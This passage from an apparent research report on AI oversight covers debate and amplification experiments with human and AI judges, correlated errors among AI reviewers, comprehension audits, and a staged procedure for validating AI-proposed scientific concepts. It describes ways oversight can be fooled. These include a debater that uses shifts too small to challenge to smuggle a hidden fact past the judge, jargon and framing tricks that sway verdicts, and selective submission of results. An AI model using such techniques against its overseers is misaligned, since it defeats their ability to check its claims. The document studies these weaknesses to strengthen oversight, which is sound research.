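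Another method is recursive decomposition, also called amplification. A person splits a hard question into sub-questions, AI systems answer them, and the person combines the answers. Irving and colleagues consider this closely related to debate, since both break a problem into a tree of smaller ones. When the concept is new, the main difference is that the person chooses the sub-questions in amplification, while in debate an opponent who has the concept chooses them. A metallurgist who has never heard of K may not know which sub-questions matter, just as chemists in 1930 had no reason to ask how a refrigerant might affect sunlight.

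Developers could remove this difference by training an AI system to ask the questions most likely to expose an inconsistency. The obfuscation problem would remain because the tree may contain a question that the system cannot answer correctly. A better questioner also would not help if the smallest question still contained a word that nobody could define.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also reports a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. When the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system was fixed, debate had the highest success rate. In all four games, the success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

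### What human judges did

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels of a handwritten digit, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters each committed to a digit and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The judge lacked information but had the concepts it needed, because the team had trained it to recognise all ten digits.

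Later experiments used human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them were likely to know, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Some judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer.

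| What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate about the same statements | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate about a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with a weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the first and last changes were statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that what people learned carried over to related points. Judges who read a debate alone were still wrong more than 40% of the time. AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall was not quite significant.

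In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied judges who had reason to trust the system they were checking. In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered specialised questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. They knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate on questions where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, people researched the model's answers online, some with research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

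Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They concluded that people probably succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. A judge who used this strategy on questions about a new concept would always defer to the model.

Judges are also sensitive to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the 68 debates, one side repeated an early framing, added length, used fallacies or used technical jargon. Overall, these tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effect of jargon alone was 7.2 points, but no single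 trick had a statistically significant effect. The team had kept only versions that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical jargon may have a smaller effect.

The jargon result is worrying for the evaluation of new concepts, because a useful new term and an empty one look alike to a judge who knows neither. The judges in this study could at least go back to the clues. A judge who knows K only from the debate may have little to go on besides how confidently the debaters use the word.

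### Honest debaters and the choice of concepts

Even a debate that ends in the correct verdict can mislead a judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe but also wants people to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Using only accurate evidence, the debater can choose facts that prove the bridge is unsafe and also suggest neglect.

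Holland and colleagues analyse this in a version of doubly-efficient debate. Alice reports a probability in each of T rounds, shifting it by a small amount Δ, up if a hidden fact is true and down if it is false. When Δ is small enough, Bob can't successfully challenge any single report, and Alice wins about as often as she would without the shifts. But the information about the hidden fact in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the fact can be inferred from the transcript. Alice can therefore make her shifts a tenth as large and still reveal the fact by using a hundred times as many rounds.

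They also offer a partial remedy, which is to let Bob challenge the average drift over the last W rounds. The smallest drift he can catch then shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. But a longer window means more work for the judge, and the guarantee covers only the strategy they studied. Their theorems are about the information in a transcript, not its effect on people's beliefs, and they did not test human judges.

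Choosing a concept gives a debater the same sort of freedom. Suppose K-blades are exactly the blades that one factory cooled too quickly. "K-blades crack early" and "blades that cool too quickly crack early" would then be true of the same blades, and a debater could use either to win an argument about whether to ground an aircraft. The first suggests that the airline should replace some blades, and the second that the factory should change its process. If an AI system used the first description in hundreds of correct arguments, engineers might come to treat K as a basic property of metal, even though no one had argued that it was one.

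A debate about the aircraft would not correct this, because Bob has no reason to attack a description that leads to the right verdict. The overseers would need a separate debate about the concept, in which Bob could propose a rival category that fits the same blades. The debaters would then have to find a case where the two categories lead to different predictions, such as a slowly cooled blade that the system labels K.

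### An experiment on concepts new to science

None of these experiments tested judges on a concept new to their science, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Carro and colleagues chose topics that were unfamiliar to the judges but not to specialists. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debaters a calculator that the judge lacked, but the questions were on school mathematics.

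A research team could fill the gap with simulated materials. It would write programs that produce familiar measurements, such as hardness and nickel content, for invented alloys. In half of the programs, a hidden variable with no counterpart in metallurgy would make some alloys resist fatigue. In the other half, the alloys that resist fatigue would only have come from the same furnace, and the pattern would disappear when production moved to another one. An AI system would search the data for categories and propose them under new names. The team could then run each program under new conditions to check which categories were sound.

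Metallurgists would act as judges. Each would see one proposed category and estimate the probability that it would still predict fatigue in alloys from a new furnace. Some would read only the system's case for the category, and others would read a debate. In both cases, half of the categories would be defined in known terms and half would exist only as the output of a trained network, which makes four conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 65%, the team would need about 170 judgements in each condition, or 680 in all. Some transcripts should replace the category's new name with a plain label such as "group 7", to measure how much the name affects the judges' estimates.

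Accuracy alone would be a poor measure. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that current models usually tell the truth, so a judge who always believed them would score well without doing any oversight. They instead measure how much more the judge believes an agent arguing for the true answer than one arguing for the false answer. If the judge gives the first agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and the second's 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In their small experiment, which used an AI model as the judge, debate gave honest agents a larger advantage than the other methods they tried.

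With new concepts, debate should widen this difference most when the category has a definition that the debaters can spell out. If debate raised metallurgists' confidence in sound and spurious categories equally, it would be working as persuasion. The simulation's hidden variable might also be easier for the judges to grasp than a category that an AI system found in real metal, because the people who wrote the programs chose that variable.

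## How the validation of AI-proposed concepts could be organised

Whatever the outcome of a debate about a new concept, someone still has to decide what a laboratory or hospital may do with it. Two proposals from October 2026 are relevant to that decision, though neither is specifically about new concepts.

### Results that work before anyone understands them

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, suppose for the sake of argument that AI does the main work of science more efficiently than people, with fewer errors and less bias. They argue that people should keep doing science anyway, because one aim of science is for people to understand the world and decide together what to do in it. Correct findings that nobody can explain would not meet that aim.

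From this they derive a two-part test for handing a research task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must keep judging which questions matter and what the findings mean. AI can therefore do most of the checking that results reproduce, provided the researchers understand the work being checked. It should not make the final judgement about what the results mean, because the community would then be accepting them on trust.

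Heidari and Mohseni expect AI to produce verified results faster than people can turn them into understood ones. They propose four rules for managing the gap:

- Authors who report a result that an AI system found say whether anyone can explain it.
- Authors disclose when an argument relies on a result that nobody understands.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining verified results, and institutions give credit for it.
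- That work starts with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that bear on what people should pursue.

A paper that introduces a new concept should label whether the concept has been verified, separately from any claim about it. Otherwise, readers will assume that a check on one was a check on both. For example, if a laboratory confirms that the alloys an AI system calls K resist fatigue, that claim is verified, but K could still be two kinds of alloy, or a by-product of one furnace.

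Heidari and Mohseni say their rules govern what the scientific record treats as understood, not what doctors may use. This is their reply to the objection that people will die while researchers try to understand a treatment. Doctors relied on general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. A treatment that succeeds in trials can go to patients while researchers look for the mechanism. In an emergency, even researchers may proceed without understanding if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide on this democratically, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later explanation. They concede that money spent explaining a treatment that already works is not available for finding new ones.

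This is a good reply when a drug treats a familiar disease, because researchers can count deaths and recoveries in a trial. It is weaker when researchers use the new concept to choose the trial's patients. If an AI system identifies patients with "K-disease" from their scans, a successful trial supports the drug only for patients whom that system would identify from similar scans. Until somebody understands K-disease, no one can say which changes of scanner or hospital would matter.

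### Examining the people responsible

Labels also depend on authors correctly judging what they understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing that understanding directly. It focuses on the leading AI companies, where AI writes most of the new code and staff may approve work they can't follow.

In a comprehension audit, outside auditors with long-term access to a company choose a piece of work, such as a change to how it trains its models. They study the work and then call in the people responsible at short notice. For perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer, and the auditors look for understanding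 that existed when the team approved the work. The depth required depends on the subject:

| Depth of understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, the behaviour of the software, how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour |

The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the shortcoming. If failures recur or affect a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, because people who fear punishment have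 more reason to bluff.

Auditors would examine only a sample of a company's projects. If a quarter of the projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75¹⁷, which is less than 1%. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. No company has piloted the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of at least 22 audits would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time.

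Much of this could carry over to science, where doctoral candidates already defend their work in oral examinations. A drug regulator could hold back approval just as an AI company would hold back a release. But the tiers would have to change. They do not require people to explain a model's inner workings, and a new concept may exist only there, so a team could pass without being able to say what K is.

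A bigger limitation is that the grading rules do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. Blondlot could have spent ninety minutes explaining his prism, his spark and his reasoning about N-rays, and would probably have passed even though N-rays do not exist. An audit can reveal that nobody understands a concept, but evidence that the concept is sound has to come from elsewhere.

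### A procedure in six steps

The procedure below combines these proposals with existing scientific practice. People have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence on an AI-proposed concept.

Validation begins with a record of the concept's origin: the model and its version, the prompts, the data it searched and the people who directed it. The checklist in *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) could serve as a template. Researchers who use it to report a measurement made with AI define what they measured, say whether they validated it, and write "unknown" where they can't answer. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) would also separate the information a system started with from the measurements it obtained through its own actions. Such a record would have settled part of the dispute over the ART enzymes.

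Current practice falls short of this. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs it released in October. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a fuller attempt, in which software sealed a project's records as the work happened. A preregistered test came back "No-Go", and the project's stopping rule then halted the work against the wishes of the people running it. This is only one case, and the paper does not claim that the records improved the research.

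Next, the proposers register predictions before anyone runs a test. They might predict that K-alloys will outlast ordinary ones by at least 30% at 400 °C, that banded alloys without nickel will not, and that remelting an alloy will destroy K. Overseers can check these predictions without knowing what K is. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) would allow later revisions as long as the record separates them from the original predictions. Medical researchers already register their trials this way.

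People with no stake in the result then repeat the tests, just as independent panels judge claims of new elements. For K, they should obtain alloys from other furnaces and measure fatigue by another method. *Discovery Foundation Models* recommends that reports state what differed between two checks (the data, model family, institution, instrument, protocol or analysis), not just how many checks there were.

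The fourth step is a teaching test, in which people from outside the project study labelled samples and then classify new ones. They should also study categories the organisers know to be spurious, a comparison that the grandmasters' chess study lacked. A concept that nobody can learn may still go forward as verified but not understood, with tighter limits on its use.

A concept that gets this far receives a provisional status, which limits how people may use it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes exploratory, protocol-valid and replicated results, and overseers could set permitted uses for similar grades of concept. An exploratory K could guide the choice of samples to test. A replicated K could help set an inspection schedule. A safety standard should not rest on K alone until somebody understands K.

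Finally, the overseers state in advance what would lead them to withdraw the concept. They could withdraw it if a registered prediction fails, if an ordinary explanation turns up, such as a shared furnace, or if a rival category predicts better. They would also need a list of the work that relies on K, which Heidari and Mohseni's disclosure rule would provide.

Drug regulators have tried these last two steps. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Further trials did not show that patients lived longer, and in 2011 the agency withdrew that approval but kept the drug's approvals for other cancers.

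### What a second check is worth

How well a procedure like this works depends on how often each check passes a false kind, and on whether different checks pass the same false kinds. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems propose 1,000 kinds, of which 20 are real, and that a check passes 90% of the real kinds and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real kinds | False kinds | Share that are real |
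|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one check | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| After a second, independent check | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| After a second check that shares a flaw | 16.2 | 24.5 | 40% |

One check removes 95% of the false kinds, but most of the kinds that pass are still false because so many were false to begin with. Adding a second, independent check makes that share much lower. In the last row, the two checks share a flaw, so half of the false kinds that pass the first check also pass the second. This could happen if, for example, both laboratories tested alloys from the same furnace.

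Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.25% of false claims. In the last row of the table, both accept 2.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between their errors.

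Gorbett and colleagues measured this correlation for pairs of language models that judged simple factual claims. With one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example above, 46% of the accepted kinds would be real at the first correlation and 53% at the second. Choosing a second checker from another family would therefore help a little but fall far short of the 87% that independence would give. In the team's data, pairs from different families accepted slightly fewer of the same false claims than same-family pairs did with this method, and slightly more with another method.

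### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

Two reviewers built on the same model could be even worse. If every copy of the model accepted exactly what the first accepted, the share of real kinds would stay at 27% no matter how many copies were added.

Adding reviewers from several companies helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, was neutral towards it or contradicted it. When n judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

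n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With r at 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so ambiguous sentences might account for some of the errors, but differences in difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

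Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time in one dataset, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. Changing the type of AI judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models correlated with those of models designed for making decisions.

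None of these studies involved new concepts, but work on peer review comes closer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. An AI reviewer therefore adds many useful criticisms, though a second one adds fewer new ones.

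AI reviewers' scores also depend on how a paper is written. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a language model rewrite papers without changing the science, and AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. A whole panel of AI reviewers could therefore give a spurious concept high scores because the paper is well written.

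Overseers can catch some of the errors that reviewers share by asking them to judge opposite claims separately, such as "K-alloys outlast ordinary alloys" and "ordinary alloys outlast K-alloys". If two reviewers accept both claims, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues point out that this check misses reviewers who are consistently wrong. An overseer who can afford nine reviews would do better to get one or two from AI systems and spend the rest of the money on a laboratory test.

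### More proposals than people can examine

Too many proposals could overwhelm any such procedure. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, make this objection to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using its proof, which takes human attention, and that attention is limited. In their view, flooding the literature ensures that attention will run out before people have separated the worthwhile results from the rest. For theorems, a proof checker supplies much of the certainty that once had to come from readers. The objection is stronger for new kinds of alloy, which have no such checker.

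A larger volume of proposals also makes each check less informative. If AI systems proposed 10,000 kinds and still only 20 were real, 517 would pass one check, and 18 of those would be real. After two independent checks, only 39% of the remaining kinds would be real, about the same share as after two flawed checks with 1,000 proposals.

The best response is to examine only the concepts that somebody wants to rely on, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm. Checks that take little effort should come first. In the original example, one automated check would leave 67 kinds for people to examine instead of 1,000. Heidari and Mohseni also suggest limiting how many papers each author may submit, which would give proposers a reason to do more filtering themselves.

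Experts may also lose the skills they need for this work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from research on automation that people who supervise AI systems gradually lose their ability to spot mistakes. Software reviewers show signs of paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues found that by mid-2026, human reviewers of open-source AI projects wrote at most about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, and contributors were also submitting far more code.

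Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and record their own view before seeing the system's. They also suggest planting known errors in a system's output to see whether overseers notice them. For new concepts, this would measure the error rates assumed in the arithmetic above. If organisers planted 1,000 spurious kinds and about 50 passed the first check, they could count how many of those also passed the second. If 25 did, the two checks would share a serious flaw. The planted kinds would have to resemble the mistakes that AI systems make, or the test would overstate how well overseers catch them.

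### Developers who control the evidence

AI companies hold the models and the records that overseers need, and they may pay the auditors or decide whether to give them access. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors in this position have a reason to overlook problems. The strongest remedy they describe is a law requiring outside audits by auditors the company does not choose.

Mathematicians have tried a voluntary arrangement. In September 2026 OpenAI approached several of them about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members take no payment and publish their advice. Hairer (2026), a member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members have signed nothing restricting what they may say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

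AGMAI has shown that it will criticise the companies it advises. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. But AGMAI cannot force companies to comply.

A company can also mislead overseers without hiding anything about the concepts it submits. If it ran its own check on 1,000 kinds and submitted only the 67 that passed, overseers who ran a similar check might be impressed when nearly all 67 passed again. Overseers need to know how many kinds the company tested. OpenAI disclosed the equivalent number for its mathematics. According to Leech and colleagues, the model reported solutions or partial solutions for 372 of about 4,000 problems.

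### Real kinds that fail

Every additional check also rejects some real kinds. If each check independently passes 90% of them, two checks reject about four of the 20, and five reject about eight. In the example, a third independent check would leave almost no false kinds, so a fourth and fifth would mostly reject real ones.

Some of these losses would be due to chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* notes that in 2014 and 2021 a leading AI conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Other losses would be systematic, since a panel in 1910 would have had sound reasons to reject the concept of the isotope, and better instruments or theory might have changed its mind.

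Overseers should keep a public record of rejected concepts and the reasons for each rejection, so that others can retest the concepts. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly argues for publishing failed experiments, partly because AI systems could learn from them.

Overseers can also set a lower bar where mistakes are cheap. If relying on a real kind brings a benefit B and relying on a false one does harm H, then relying on a kind that is real with probability p is worthwhile on average when

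pB > (1 − p)H.

Acting on a kind that has passed two flawed checks and is 40% likely to be real is worthwhile only if the benefit of being right is more than one and a half times the harm of being wrong. A metallurgist deciding which alloy to test next could easily accept those odds, since a mistake would waste an afternoon, but an airline deciding whether to stop inspecting its K-blades could not.
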